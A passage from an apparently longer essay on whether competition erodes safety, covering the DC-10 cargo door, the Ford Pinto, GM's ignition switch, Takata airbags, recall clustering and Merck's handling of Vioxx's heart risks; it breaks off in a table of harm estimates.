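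Convair's managers did not pass the memorandum on. According to Design News, they reasoned that McDonnell Douglas must already know about the faults and that it was not Convair's job to point them out. They were largely right that the company knew. But Applegate had also judged in the memorandum that the chosen fixes would fail, and McDonnell Douglas never had to respond to that judgement. The memorandum became public only through the lawsuits that followed the next accident.

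### Turkish Airlines 981

On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Orly airport in Paris for London. A strike at British Airways had filled it with stranded passengers. About ten minutes after take-off, at roughly 12,000 feet, the rear cargo door came off. The floor collapsed, six passengers fell out with their seats, and the crew lost control. The aircraft hit the forest of Ermenonville 77 seconds later, killing all 346 people on board.

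McDonnell Douglas had finished building this DC-10 about three months after it issued the bulletins, and the factory's records wrongly showed that workers had fitted the support plate. The locking pins were also out of adjustment, and should have extended 6.35 millimetres beyond the flanges that held them, but stopped 1.6 millimetres short. *Engines and latch TC-JAV* describes the French commission of inquiry's door tests, which showed that about 50 pounds was enough to force the handle with the pins as they were, but that nobody could have forced it if the pins had been correctly set, even without the plate.

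| | Windsor, 1972 | Turkish Airlines 981, 1974 |
|---|---|---|
| Force that closed the handle in tests, with the door unlocked | about 120 pounds | about 50 pounds |
| Cockpit warning light | went out too early | went out too early |
| Above the rear hold | an empty lounge | rows of occupied seats |
| Controls after the floor fell | damaged but partly usable | beyond recovery |
| Deaths | 0 of 67 | 346 of 346 |

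The man who closed the door at Orly noticed nothing unusual. Nobody had taught him to look through the peephole, and he could not read English or French, the possible languages of the instructions beside it.

The French commission concluded that all these risks had been evident since Windsor but that "no efficacious corrective action had followed". Its findings appear in *Conclusions TC-JAV*, part of a report that British investigators issued in translation as *8/1976 Turkish Airlines DC-10, TC-JAV, 3 March 1974* (1976). The commission wanted regulators to issue binding directives whenever safety was at serious risk, whatever the financial consequences. The FAA had already issued one for the door, dated 6 March 1974, three days after the crash, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974). The FAA later also required vents in the floor.

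### How much did Lockheed have to do with it?

The agreement between Shaffer and McGowen weakened a safeguard, which very probably contributed to the deaths. There is no proof, however, that competition with Lockheed was the reason for the agreement.

McDonnell Douglas never officially explained why it opposed a directive. Time suggested that it wanted to avoid bad publicity for a new aircraft. That makes sense, because the FAA announced directives through the press and foreign embassies, and an airline worried by the news could have ordered the L-1011 instead. The FAA's account also describes the agreement in the context of the sales contest, but it was written afterward, and neither it nor Shaffer's recollection includes any remark by McGowen about Lockheed. Competitive pressure is a plausible motive, and better supported than for the Comet, but it is still an inference.

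Weak regulation explains a good deal even without competition between manufacturers. The NTSB complained that only about half the design changes it recommended became directives. A congressional inquiry found in the FAA "a sluggishness that approaches an indifference to public safety" and concluded that it had left too much to the manufacturer. The same criticism returned decades later over delegated certification, in which a manufacturer's own employees do approval work for the regulator. The inquiry also told the agency to stop balancing passengers' safety against the economic health of the airlines, a habit that would have favoured McDonnell Douglas even if Lockheed had never built an airliner.

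Lockheed was in the same race and had weaker finances after large cost overruns on government contracts, yet no L-1011 crashed because of a cargo door. Rivalry therefore cannot fully explain the DC-10's design.

A directive might not have saved the passengers of Flight 981. The factory had recorded work that it had not done, and it might have made the same false entry under a directive. Bruce Page, one of three Sunday Times journalists who wrote a book on the crash, said in 1976 that they had been unable to find out how that happened. But Turkish Airlines would have learned from a directive that the fix was compulsory, and somebody might then have checked the door.

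Vents in the floor would have protected the aircraft more reliably, because they did not depend on the door, the paperwork or the man at Orly. The only documented reason for their absence after Windsor is Shaffer's doubt that they were feasible. His real concern may have been cost or sales, but nothing in his letter suggests that competition with Lockheed influenced him.

In 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed, killing 273 people. Design News attributes the accident to unapproved maintenance practices and further design weaknesses. The FAA temporarily grounded every DC-10, and much of the public lost faith in the aircraft. Chuck Miller, a former director of aviation safety at the NTSB, had argued in 1976 that safety and profit conflict only in the short term, and that skimping on safety saves a few dollars for a few months. If McDonnell Douglas did try to protect sales by resisting a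 directive, it benefited for only 21 months.

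## The Ford Pinto and carmakers' recall decisions, from 1967

In the 1960s foreign carmakers were winning American buyers with small, cheap cars such as the Volkswagen Beetle. Lee Iacocca, a Ford vice president, argued that German and Japanese firms would take the whole market for subcompacts, the smallest class of car, unless Ford built one. Planning began in the summer of 1967, and the Ford Pinto went on sale on 11 September 1970. Competition clearly prompted Ford to build the Pinto, whereas Lockheed's influence on the DC-10 is inferred.

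The Pinto later became the standard example of a company letting people burn to death to save a few dollars. Much of that story is wrong, but part of the case against Ford is valid.

### A new car in 25 months

Iacocca wanted the Pinto to weigh no more than 2,000 pounds and cost no more than $2,000. American carmakers normally took about 43 months to develop a new model, but Ford took about 25 for the Pinto. It saved time by making the factory's tools while engineers were still designing the car, which froze the basic structure early. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a ruling on a fatal Pinto fire, the California Court of Appeal described the car's development as "a rush project" in which styling dictated the engineering more than usual.

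The Pinto's fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, with only 9 or 10 inches of space to absorb a rear impact. In a rear-end collision, the crumpling body pushed the tank forward against the gear housing between the rear wheels (the differential), where exposed bolt heads could puncture it. The filler pipe could also tear out of the tank, and fuel could enter the cabin through floor seams that split open.

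In Ford's own crash tests, prototypes leaked fuel when hit from behind at 21 mph, and so did a production Pinto that struck a fixed barrier at the same speed. Cars with a rubber bladder inside the tank passed at 21 mph, and cars with the tank above the axle passed at 31 mph. The court listed what such changes would have cost.

| Change | Cost per car |
|---|---|
| Smooth differential housing | $2.10 |
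| Shield between the housing and the tank | $2.35 |
| Side and cross members to stiffen the rear | $4.20 |
| Nylon bladder inside the tank | $5.25 to $8.00 |
| Eight more inches of crush space | $6.40 |
| Tank above the axle, with a protective barrier | $9.95 |
| Stiffer rear, smooth housing, better bumper and more crush space together | $15.30 |

These figures come from an appeal court, which had to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the victims because the jury had found for them. They also leave out the cost of delay. A shield is a small part, but moving the tank would have meant redesigning the back of the car, and Ford had left itself little time for that.

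The schedule may not explain where Ford put the fuel tank, however. Danley (2005), in *Polishing up the Pinto*, reports that some Ford documents suggest the company first planned to put it above the axle, but changed the plan because a tank there would have intruded on the hatchback version's luggage space. Placing the tank behind the axle was also normal for small American cars, although the court found that European and Japanese makers preferred to put it above the axle.

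No federal rule covered fuel leaks in rear-end crashes when the Pinto went on sale. In January 1969 the agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) proposed a test in which a moving barrier would hit the car at 20 mph. In August 1970, as Pinto production began, the agency proposed a fixed barrier instead, which is a much harsher test because a car hit by a moving barrier rolls forward and absorbs less of the energy. Ford decided to meet the moving-barrier standard voluntarily by 1973. A binding rule for rear impacts did not take effect until the 1977 models.

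### The memorandum

*Pinto Madness*, a 1977 article in Mother Jones, made the car notorious. In it, Mark Dowie accused Ford of knowingly selling a firetrap because paying for deaths was cheaper than preventing them. His most damaging evidence was a cost-benefit analysis that two Ford employees, Grush and Saunby, had written in 1973.

| | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.0 million |
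| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.5 million |
| **Total benefit** | | | **$49.5 million** |
| **Cost of the parts** | 12.5 million vehicles | $11 | **$137.5 million** |

The calculation is real, but it was not about the Pinto. The 12.5 million vehicles were a year's American sales of cars and light trucks by all manufacturers. The parts were meant to limit fuel leaks in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford sent the analysis to NHTSA to argue against a proposed rule, and based its values for deaths and injuries on NHTSA's own figures. Those values represented losses to society, not the damages Ford expected to pay in court. The document appeared about three years after the Pinto went on sale, so it cannot have guided the car's design.

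The analysis can still be criticised as an argument about regulation, because its result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to a life. The proposed rule would have broken even if each death avoided were valued at about $690,000. But weighing costs in this way was standard practice for both the industry and its regulator.

In April 1971 Ford's senior managers discussed a report on what a federal fuel-system standard would cost the company and how much it could save by deferring even minimal fixes. The report is less famous than the 1973 memorandum but more awkward for Ford, because it concerned fuel tanks in the company's own cars and the memorandum did not. Six months after that discussion, Ford built the Pinto at the centre of the *Grimshaw* case.

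### What survives of the case against Ford

In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz rebutted the popular story. *Mother Jones* had put the death toll at 500 to 900. NHTSA counted 27 deaths in rear-end Pinto crashes with fire between 1970 and mid-1977, but did not establish how many of the victims would have survived the impact without a fire.

The Pinto was not unusually deadly overall. Danley reproduces figures from Schwartz that show 7.0 fatal accidents with fire a year for every million Pintos, against 7.3 for small cars in general. Schwartz's own calculation put the Pinto's total death rate 8.7% below the average for subcompacts in 1975 and 4.7% below it in 1976, while Volkswagen's Beetle did considerably worse.

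But those averages include crashes in which the position of the tank hardly matters. The writer Malcolm Gladwell, in a passage reposted on Slashdot, uses Schwartz's figures to look at rear-end collisions separately. In 1975 and 1976, Pintos made up 1.9% of cars on American roads and were involved in 1.9% of fatal fires, but in 4.1% of deaths from fires after rear-end collisions. A Ford analysis covering 1975 to 1980 found a smaller gap, with the Pinto's death rate in such fires about a fifth higher than that of comparable cars. Neither comparison is precise, because the numbers of deaths are small, the Beetle's tank was not in the rear, and the later Pintos in Ford's sample had a modified fuel system.

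The Pinto was roughly as safe as its competitors in most crashes, but probably worse in the kind that made it famous, rear impacts that caused fires. Danley also notes that the Chevrolet Vega passed rear-impact fuel leakage tests that the Pinto failed. The Vega went on sale one day before the Pinto and was sold to the same buyers, so it is hard to argue that competition forced Ford to accept the weaker design.

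It is still disputed whether anyone at Ford knowingly chose to sell a dangerous car. Harley Copp, who had run the crash-testing programme, testified that top managers knew the fuel tank could rupture at low speed and went ahead to save money. The court thought other evidence supported him. But in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, Lee and Ermann (1999) used original documents and interviews to argue that Ford never made a "decision" to sell an unsafe car. In their account, the Pinto resulted from separate departments routinely doing their own jobs by the standards of their industry. Some engineers thought the crash tests were inconclusive and distrusted unproven designs.

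Evidence from Ford's recall office gives some support to Lee and Ermann's account. The internal recall group twice reviewed reports of Pinto fires and found no reason to act. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, Dennis Gioia, who was then recall coordinator and later became a management professor, reconstructs his own part in the case. He questions the assumption that people in organisations notice a moral dilemma when they face one. This is close to what Vaughan found at NASA, though Gioia was explaining his own failure to act, and people can remember their own conduct too favourably. Lee and Ermann's account fits the design stage better than it fits April 1971, when managers could see how much delay would save.

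### Two trials and a recall

The *Grimshaw* case began in May 1972, when a six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway. The car behind hit it at between 28 and 37 mph, and the Pinto caught fire. Lilly Gray, the driver, died of her burns, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe injuries. In February 1978 a jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

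In June 1978, days before NHTSA was to order a recall, Ford recalled about 1.5 million Pintos and near-identical Mercury Bobcats. It fitted them with a plastic shield in front of the fuel tank, a longer filler pipe and a better seal. NHTSA had based its case on an unusually severe crash test. A heavy car struck the Pinto from behind at 35 mph, with its nose weighted to slide under the Pinto's bumper and its headlights on to ignite any leaking fuel. Most other small cars of the time would have failed the test too.

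Two months after the recall, a van hit a 1973 Pinto in Indiana and three teenage girls died. Their family received the recall notice the following year. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide, the first time an American company had faced such a charge over a defective product, and a jury acquitted the company in 1980. The legal question was largely whether Ford had handled the recall recklessly, though the verdict is sometimes read as a finding that the car was safe.

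### Haste, price or habit

Competition from imported cars led Ford to build the Pinto, and to do it quickly. The rush probably made crash testing a weaker safeguard, because early tooling discouraged structural changes after a failed test. The fuel tank's weakness then contributed to at least some deaths. According to the plaintiffs' evidence in *Grimshaw*, the $15.30 package would have protected the tank at the speed of that collision.

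It is unclear whether Ford would have built a safer tank without competition from imports. Haste can explain why Ford did not move the tank before September 1970, but not why it waited until 1978 to fit a plastic shield that could be added to finished cars. Price competition is a better explanation, because a firm aiming for a price of $2,000 has reason to save every dollar. But the 1971 report covered Ford's other cars as well, and in September 1970 Ford had no plans to move the tank in any future model. This suggests that Ford economised in the same way across its range, probably because of its own habits and the absence of a rule as well as competition from Volkswagen.

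### General Motors and a switch that was "not a safety issue"

General Motors (GM) is the best-documented example of why carmakers take so long to recall a car once complaints arrive. Its Chevrolet Cobalt, which entered production in 2004, had an ignition switch that turned too easily. A heavy key ring or a driver's knee could knock the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the power steering and power brakes failed, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash.

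GM only began recalling the cars in February 2014. The Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws* states that the problem had gone uncorrected for 11 years in about 2.6 million cars. The 11 years are counted from an earlier model, the Saturn Ion, which had the same switch.

GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out what had gone wrong. He summarised his findings for the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014). One engineer had approved a switch far below GM's specification. Other engineers knew from the start that the cars could stall on the road, but did not regard this as a safety issue. Those who investigated in 2004 and 2005 did not realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

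Because of that classification, engineers discussed whether repairs were worth the money, as they would for a rattling door. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes a quality manager who experienced a moving stall himself and still considered it a matter of convenience. According to The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), one fix would have cost less than a dollar per car plus $400,000 for tooling, and GM rejected it in 2005 as "not an acceptable business case". Instead, GM sent dealers a service bulletin, the same kind of optional advice that McDonnell Douglas had issued about its cargo door.

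Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) explains that one of the GM committees that considered the switch included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, so that somebody would notice when a fault in one system affected another. Nobody on the committee connected the switch to the airbags, though people outside GM had done so by 2007.

In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one without changing the part number. For years afterwards investigators could not understand why newer Cobalts had so many fewer failures when the switch was supposedly identical. The engineer later told GM's safety engineers that he had never changed it. In 2013 an expert working for a victim's lawyer discovered the change by taking apart two generations of switches. GM took another ten months to announce a recall.

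The death toll from GM's faulty ignition switch depends on what is counted. GM at first acknowledged 13 deaths in 54 crashes, but its compensation fund eventually paid claims for 124. In its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, the Center for Auto Safety objected that treating the fault as an airbag defect left out people who died in crashes caused by the stall itself. It cited 2,004 claims of death or injury in the recalled models that GM had reported to NHTSA, although a claim does not establish that the switch was to blame.

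General Motors employees weighed the cost of a repair that would have saved lives, but they thought the repair was a matter of convenience. GM took comfort from Valukas's finding of no evidence that any employee had traded safety against cost, but this is true only in a narrow sense, because the employees didn't see the repair as a safety matter. An internal document published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) put the cost of new switches at $37.7 million and the cost of inserts to stop the key ring from pulling on the key at $14.2 million. Those sums were small for GM, which later forfeited $900 million to the US government.

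Nothing in Valukas's testimony suggests that a competitor's move influenced any of this, so the case fails on the first of the four questions. He had reason to be lenient with GM, since his law firm regularly worked for the company, and the Center for Auto Safety complained that he had not examined the original choice of switch in 2001. Competition may well have contributed to GM's general habit of cutting costs, but confusion, poor records and a mistaken label are enough to explain the delay.

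### Takata's cheaper airbags

Competition on price is easier to see among the firms that sell parts to carmakers. The Japanese company Takata dominated the American airbag market, and Steinzor (2015) describes the discovery that its airbags could fire shrapnel into people's faces. The cause was ammonium nitrate, the propellant Takata used to inflate the bags. It was cheaper than the compounds competitors used, but it can break down after years of heat and humidity. It then burns too fast and bursts its metal container.

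Former scientists at Autoliv, a competing supplier, later told reporters that GM had asked their company in the late 1990s to match Takata's price or risk losing GM's business. The scientists had tested ammonium nitrate and judged it too dangerous. Takata pleaded guilty in 2017 to fraud for giving carmakers false test data. By then its airbags had led to the largest recall in automotive history, and they have killed more than two dozen people in the United States.

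The pressure here came mainly from carmakers as customers. A carmaker that chooses parts on price, and cannot examine what is inside them, rewards the supplier with the lowest standards. The Autoliv scientists' account deserves some caution because they were describing a competitor, but Autoliv's refusal shows that a supplier could decline to follow that competitor. The false data matter more for the fourth question, because if carmakers had seen the true results, some would probably have rejected the inflators at any price, and price competition alone would have done much less harm.

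### Waiting for another carmaker to go first

A carmaker that announces a recall faces repair bills, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and its share price usually falls. If the price falls less when other carmakers are also recalling cars, a firm has a reason to delay its own recall until others announce theirs. Mukherjee and colleagues, in *Hiding in the Herd*, tested this idea on 3,117 American car recalls from 1966 to 2013.

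They used a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. Seismologists use it for aftershocks. In its simplest form, the expected rate of recalls on day *t* is

μ + Σ *g*(*t* − *tᵢ*)

where μ is the background rate, the *tᵢ* are the dates of earlier recalls, and *g* is the extra push from each of them, which fades with time. The fitted model sorts recalls into leaders, which start a cluster, and followers, which come in their wake. The researchers then compared how share prices moved after each kind.

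The study found that 73% of recalls occurred in clusters. On average, a cluster began after 16 days without a recall, lasted 34 days and contained 7.6 recalls besides the first. The first company to announce a recall in a cluster had a fall in share price up to 67% larger than that of a company that announced later. If a later company lost $60 million in market value, the first might lose $100 million. Among the later companies, those that announced soon after the first had the smallest falls. The first company's fall was larger when more time had passed since the previous cluster ended.

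This gives each firm a reason to wait for a rival to recall first. Suppose the firm in that example sees an even chance that a rival will announce a recall this month. Waiting then saves it an expected $20 million, half of the $40 million difference, minus the cost of any injuries and damages the extra month adds. Its rivals can reason in the same way, and the longer they all stay silent, the more it costs to recall first. Competition here makes firms delay, whereas in the races described so far it made them hurry to keep rivals from getting ahead. A developer deciding whether to withdraw an AI model could face a similar choice.

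The 73% figure makes the bunching look stronger than it is. Spread evenly over 48 years, 3,117 recalls come to one every five or six days, so about six would fall in any 34-day period even if firms did not influence each other. An average cluster contains between eight and nine. The argument therefore depends more on the model and the share prices than on the raw counts. Recalls can also bunch for innocent reasons. Several carmakers may have bought the same faulty part, as they did from Takata, or one firm's announcement may prompt others to check their own cars, as a regulator would want.

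Roddel (2021), in *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties*, a summary from the University of Notre Dame, quotes a suggestion from the study that clustering may help explain delays such as GM's. Clustering can explain very little of GM's delay, which lasted about a decade, because if clusters form every few weeks, a firm that wants the cover of other recalls need not wait long. It could plausibly explain the last weeks before an announcement, when managers already know a recall is coming.

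The study gives reasonable evidence that rivals' announcements influence the timing of recalls. A late recall weakens a safeguard because people keep driving the defective cars. But the study did not measure how many people were hurt in the meantime. It also did not measure when each firm first knew of its defect, because NHTSA did not require carmakers to report that date. The US Food and Drug Administration did require it for drugs and medical devices, which let the agency measure the delay. Kaitlin Wowak, one of the researchers, wants the same rule for cars. It would discourage waiting and show whether a carmaker had held back an announcement or, like GM in 2005, had not understood its own car.

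## The COX-2 painkiller race and the withdrawal of Vioxx, 1991 to 2007

The head of research at Merck, the American company that made the painkiller Vioxx, recognised a heart risk in March 2000, as soon as the results of a large trial came in. Merck kept selling the drug for another four and a half years, in direct competition with Celebrex, a very similar drug. The General Motors engineers who handled the ignition switch, by contrast, did not realise how dangerous it was. Lawsuits and congressional inquiries later made Merck's internal emails and sales instructions public, so the record is much fuller than for the airliners or the cars.

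### Why a gentler painkiller might cause clots

Ordinary arthritis painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block cyclooxygenase, or COX, an enzyme that helps the body make substances that cause pain and inflammation. COX also helps protect the stomach lining, so people who take these drugs for years risk ulcers and internal bleeding.

In 1991 Daniel Simmons of Brigham Young University announced that he had discovered a second form of the enzyme cyclooxygenase (COX), according to Prospect's *How Merck made a killing* (2008). The known form, COX-1, is always active in the stomach lining and in platelets, the blood cells that clump together to form clots. COX-2 appears mostly in inflamed tissue. A drug that blocked only COX-2 ought to relieve pain without harming the stomach.

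But the two enzymes also have opposite effects on clotting, as *The sad story of Vioxx, and what we should learn from it* (Karha and Topol, 2004) explains. COX-1 in the platelets produces thromboxane, which makes them stick together and narrows the blood vessels. COX-2 produces prostacyclin, which keeps platelets apart and widens the vessels. Older painkillers reduce both substances to some degree. A drug that blocks only COX-2 removes the prostacyclin but leaves the thromboxane, which makes clots more likely. A clot in an artery of the heart or brain can cause a heart attack or a stroke.

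### What a better label was worth

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Celebrex, which Searle developed and sold together with Pfizer, in December 1998. Merck had applied for approval of Vioxx a month earlier, and the FDA, which reviews drugs under a deadline, approved it in May 1999, about five months after Celebrex.

Neither Vioxx nor Celebrex relieved pain noticeably better than older painkillers, which were much cheaper. Psaty (2004), an epidemiologist, told the Senate that all drugs of this type reduce pain to a similar degree. The main reason to pay more for either drug was to protect the stomach, yet both labels carried the standard warning about ulcers and bleeding. Merck wrote in *VIOXX™ Gastrointestinal Outcomes Research Study (VIGOR)* (2001), a briefing for the FDA's advisers, that it had run its largest trial partly to get that warning removed.

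Nobody has published an estimate of what the label alone was worth. Vioxx brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, and proof that it was easier on the stomach would have let Merck's salespeople make a claim that Celebrex's could not. In CLASS, a trial of 8,059 patients, Celebrex caused no fewer serious stomach problems over 12 months than ibuprofen or diclofenac, another older painkiller. The published paper covered only the first six months, when Celebrex had looked better.

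### The question Merck left unasked

Merck's studies before approval included 5,771 patients, but most took Vioxx only briefly. Fewer than 800 took one of the usual long-term doses for more than a year. The studies produced enough data to measure pain relief, but far too little to measure the risk of heart attacks.

The six-week studies had already shown a faint signal of cardiovascular risk. Of the 1,631 patients on Vioxx, 12 had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 1 of 412 on placebo, so the rate was about three times as high on Vioxx. Even if Vioxx had no effect, the placebo group would have one event or none by chance more than one time in five. The difference was therefore a reason to run a larger study rather than evidence of harm. The FDA's medical officer wrote that a larger database would be needed to settle the matter, and the agency approved the drug without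 waiting for one.

Merck's scientists had already predicted in November 1996 that patients on Vioxx would have more heart disease than patients on an aspirin-like drug. Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* quotes a February 1997 exchange about a planned trial. Briggs Morrison, a Merck executive, warned that if the trial barred aspirin, patients on Vioxx would have more clots, which would "kill the drug". His colleague Alise Reicin suggested leaving out patients with heart disease, so that a difference between the groups "would not be evident". Wall Street Journal reporters found other proposals to "minimize the unflattering comparison" with older drugs, according to California Healthline's *Internal E-mails Indicate Merck Was Aware of Vioxx Risks*.

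These emails can be read more mildly than they usually are. In early 1997 the worry was mainly that Vioxx would lack aspirin's protection, which is different from causing heart attacks. Aspirin also damages the stomach, so there was an honest reason to exclude it from a trial of stomach safety. But Reicin was proposing a way to hide a difference in cardiovascular risk, whatever its cause. People with heart disease did go on to take the drug, and in one later study 42% of Vioxx users had a history of major cardiovascular disease.

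Later in 1997 Garret FitzGerald of the University of Pennsylvania, whose research Merck was funding, found that Vioxx reduced prostacyclin. He suggested that Merck and a competitor should examine the risk. He told Prospect that both answered "Thank you and goodbye." The companies' fear of each other does not explain their refusals well, because if both had agreed, neither would have lost ground to the other. But both would have risked losing customers to naproxen and ibuprofen.

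### VIGOR and the missing heart attacks

VIGOR, the trial meant to improve Vioxx's label, began in January 1999. Merck's investigators randomly assigned 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis to naproxen or to Vioxx at 50 mg a day, twice the highest dose recommended for long-term use. They excluded anyone who took aspirin or had recently had heart trouble. Half the patients stayed in the trial for nine months or more.

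| | Vioxx | Naproxen |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,047 | 4,029 |
| Ulcers, bleeding and other stomach events, per 100 patients a year | 2.1 | 4.5 |
| Heart attacks | 20 | 4 |
| Heart attacks, per 100 patients a year | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, per 100 patients a year | 1.30 | 0.67 |

Psaty calculated that treating 1,000 patients for a year with Vioxx instead of naproxen would prevent 24 stomach events, about eight of them severe, and cause six more heart attacks. Patients usually recover completely from the stomach events, while about a quarter of heart attacks are fatal.

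The version of the trial published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 made the risk look smaller. It counted 17 heart attacks on Vioxx instead of 20. The researchers later explained that they had stopped counting heart attacks a month before they stopped collecting other data. The paper also described naproxen as having a fifth of the risk of Vioxx, rather than Vioxx as having five times the risk of naproxen. Merck gave the FDA the full figures, but the journal did not publish an "expression of concern" about the article until December 2005. By then the journal had sold 929,000 reprints of it, mostly to Merck.

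The three missing cases raise the ratio only from 4.25 to 5, so they matter less than their fame suggests. A careful reader could see the danger without them. Merck had also left out a graph, which it had given the FDA, showing the gap between the two groups widening during the trial. The graph would have been much harder to overlook.

### Did naproxen protect the heart?

Merck argued that Vioxx had caused no heart attacks and that naproxen had prevented some. It set out the case most fully in *FDA Advisory Committee Background Information* (2005). Naproxen taken twice a day suppressed platelet clumping almost completely between doses, as aspirin does, while ibuprofen and diclofenac did not. Flurbiprofen, a related drug, had cut heart attacks by 71% in a trial of 464 heart patients. In two trials in elderly patients with memory problems, those on Vioxx had slightly fewer heart attacks, strokes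 and other clotting events by September 2000 than those on a placebo.

The theory that naproxen protected against heart attacks was reasonable, but it is unlikely to explain the whole result, even allowing for the small number of heart attacks. Naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of them, whereas aspirin prevents about 30%. If naproxen worked as well as aspirin, the naproxen group would have had about six heart attacks without its protection. The Vioxx group would still have had more than three times as many, though that ratio is imprecise.

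In April 2001, an internal Merck analysis of the memory trials found significantly more deaths from all causes among the patients on Vioxx, and Merck did not promptly disclose it to the FDA, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. In Merck's later count, 36 patients died while taking Vioxx and 19 while taking the placebo. Merck argued that no particular cause of death stood out.

Merck's leading scientist, Edward Scolnick, who ran its research laboratories, did not believe that naproxen explained everything either. On 9 March 2000 he emailed colleagues that the heart problems were "clearly there" and that the cause was the way the drug worked, "as we worried it was". In January 2001 he told the chief executive it was impossible to prove that naproxen accounted for all of the difference.

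A trial designed to measure heart attacks could have settled the argument. Merck discussed one in 2000, but Berman quotes staff who saw no "compelling marketing need" for it and thought its "implied message" would be unfavourable. He places the discussion during the contest with Celebrex, though the staff do not mention that contest in the passages he quotes. Merck says it did decide to study Vioxx's effects on the heart, by combining results from three placebo-controlled trials of the drug against polyps and cancer. It finished the plan for this analysis in October 2002, two and a half years after VIGOR.

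### How the sales force answered doctors

Merck assigned more than 3,000 sales representatives to Vioxx. In *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians*, a memorandum to fellow Democrats on a House committee, Waxman (2005) reconstructs the representatives' instructions from over 20,000 pages of company documents.

In April 2000, a month after the VIGOR results, Merck gave its sales representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" to show to worried doctors. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were eight times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers, and 11 times less likely to die of any cause. The card left out VIGOR and used figures from the trials before approval, which were not designed to detect heart problems. Merck's 2005 summary of its osteoarthritis trials lists only 5 deaths on Vioxx and 8 on older painkillers, so a few more or fewer deaths by chance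 could have changed the ratio greatly. An FDA reviewer told the committee's staff that showing doctors such comparisons would be "ridiculous".

On 1 May 2000 Merck told its representatives to guide doctors through the card if a competitor had claimed that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. That spring it also offered them a $2,000 bonus each time Vioxx's market share passed 51%, 55% and 61%. A July memorandum to vice presidents urged the sales force to "STOP defending Vioxx against the outrageous claims from our competitors" and to talk about pain relief instead.

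In February 2001 the FDA's outside advisers voted that doctors should hear about the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial. The next day Merck ordered its representatives not to bring up the trial. If a doctor asked about it, they were to say they could not discuss it because it was not on the label. US rules did allow them to discuss safety evidence.

Merck also kept a list of doctors to "neutralise". BMJ's *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to "neutralise" and "discredit" doctors* dates the list to 1999, when competition was intense. One entry described a critic of Vioxx as loyal to Pfizer and recommended discrediting him. Merck says some doctors had been making inaccurate statements and that it wanted them to take a more balanced view.

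That summer Merck received the results of a 450-patient trial comparing Vioxx with Celebrex. Eight patients on Vioxx and two on Celebrex had minor cardiovascular problems. The numbers were small, but a Merck scientist called the result "very serious" and wanted to keep it "VERY TIGHT". A week later Merck sent the FDA an update on Vioxx that left out the cardiovascular figures.

In a public warning letter in September 2001, the FDA objected to how Merck was promoting Vioxx. Merck had responded to a critical newspaper article with a press release that claimed a "favorable" heart safety record for the drug. The FDA called this claim "simply incomprehensible" given the VIGOR results and complained that Merck had presented the naproxen theory as fact. It also criticised talks at which a Merck consultant had misled doctors. Merck replied that the talks had broken company policy and that it had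 stopped using the speaker.

The regulator was weaker in private because the law required it to agree the wording of a label with the manufacturer. In October 2001 it proposed a prominent warning that heart attacks had been five times as common on Vioxx. "It is ugly cubed," Scolnick wrote to a colleague. After six months of negotiation, the label of April 2002 mentioned the heart attacks under "precautions" instead of "warnings" and described their significance as "unknown". Merck then told its representatives to point to that word when doctors asked.

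### APPROVe and the withdrawal

The answer came from APPROVe, a trial that had begun enrolling patients in February 2000 to test whether Vioxx could prevent polyps in the bowel. Researchers gave 1,287 patients 25 mg of Vioxx a day and 1,299 a placebo, so nobody could attribute the difference to naproxen.

Patients on Vioxx had 1.08 heart attacks or strokes per 100 patients a year, against 0.48 on placebo. The ratio is 2.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.24 to 4.08, so the true increase might have been modest or very large. The safety board recommended stopping the trial. Merck learned of this on 23 September 2004 and withdrew Vioxx worldwide a week later, when about two million people were taking it.

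Merck has always stressed that it withdrew Vioxx voluntarily. The FDA had not ordered a withdrawal, and the company gave up one of its best-selling drugs within days. Merck also argued that the risk had appeared only after 18 months of use, so earlier trials could not have revealed it. That is hard to reconcile with VIGOR, in which the two groups began to diverge after about a month, although its patients took twice the dose. *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx* (Heinley, 2006) quotes a company spokesman calling any suggestion of improper development or marketing "simply false".

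### How many people Vioxx harmed

Doctors can rarely tell whether Vioxx caused a particular heart attack, because heart attacks are common. Every estimate of the toll therefore multiplies an increase in risk by a number of users, and the results differ greatly.

| Estimated extra cases | Where | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths | United States | The risk was as high as in a study that compared users of Vioxx with users of Celebrex |
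| 88,000 to 139,000 | United States | Ordinary users faced the same increase in risk as patients in VIGOR and APPROVe |
| 1.3 million heart attacks, strokes and similar events | Worldwide | All 80 million users had the 16 extra events per 1,000 patients seen in APPROVe |

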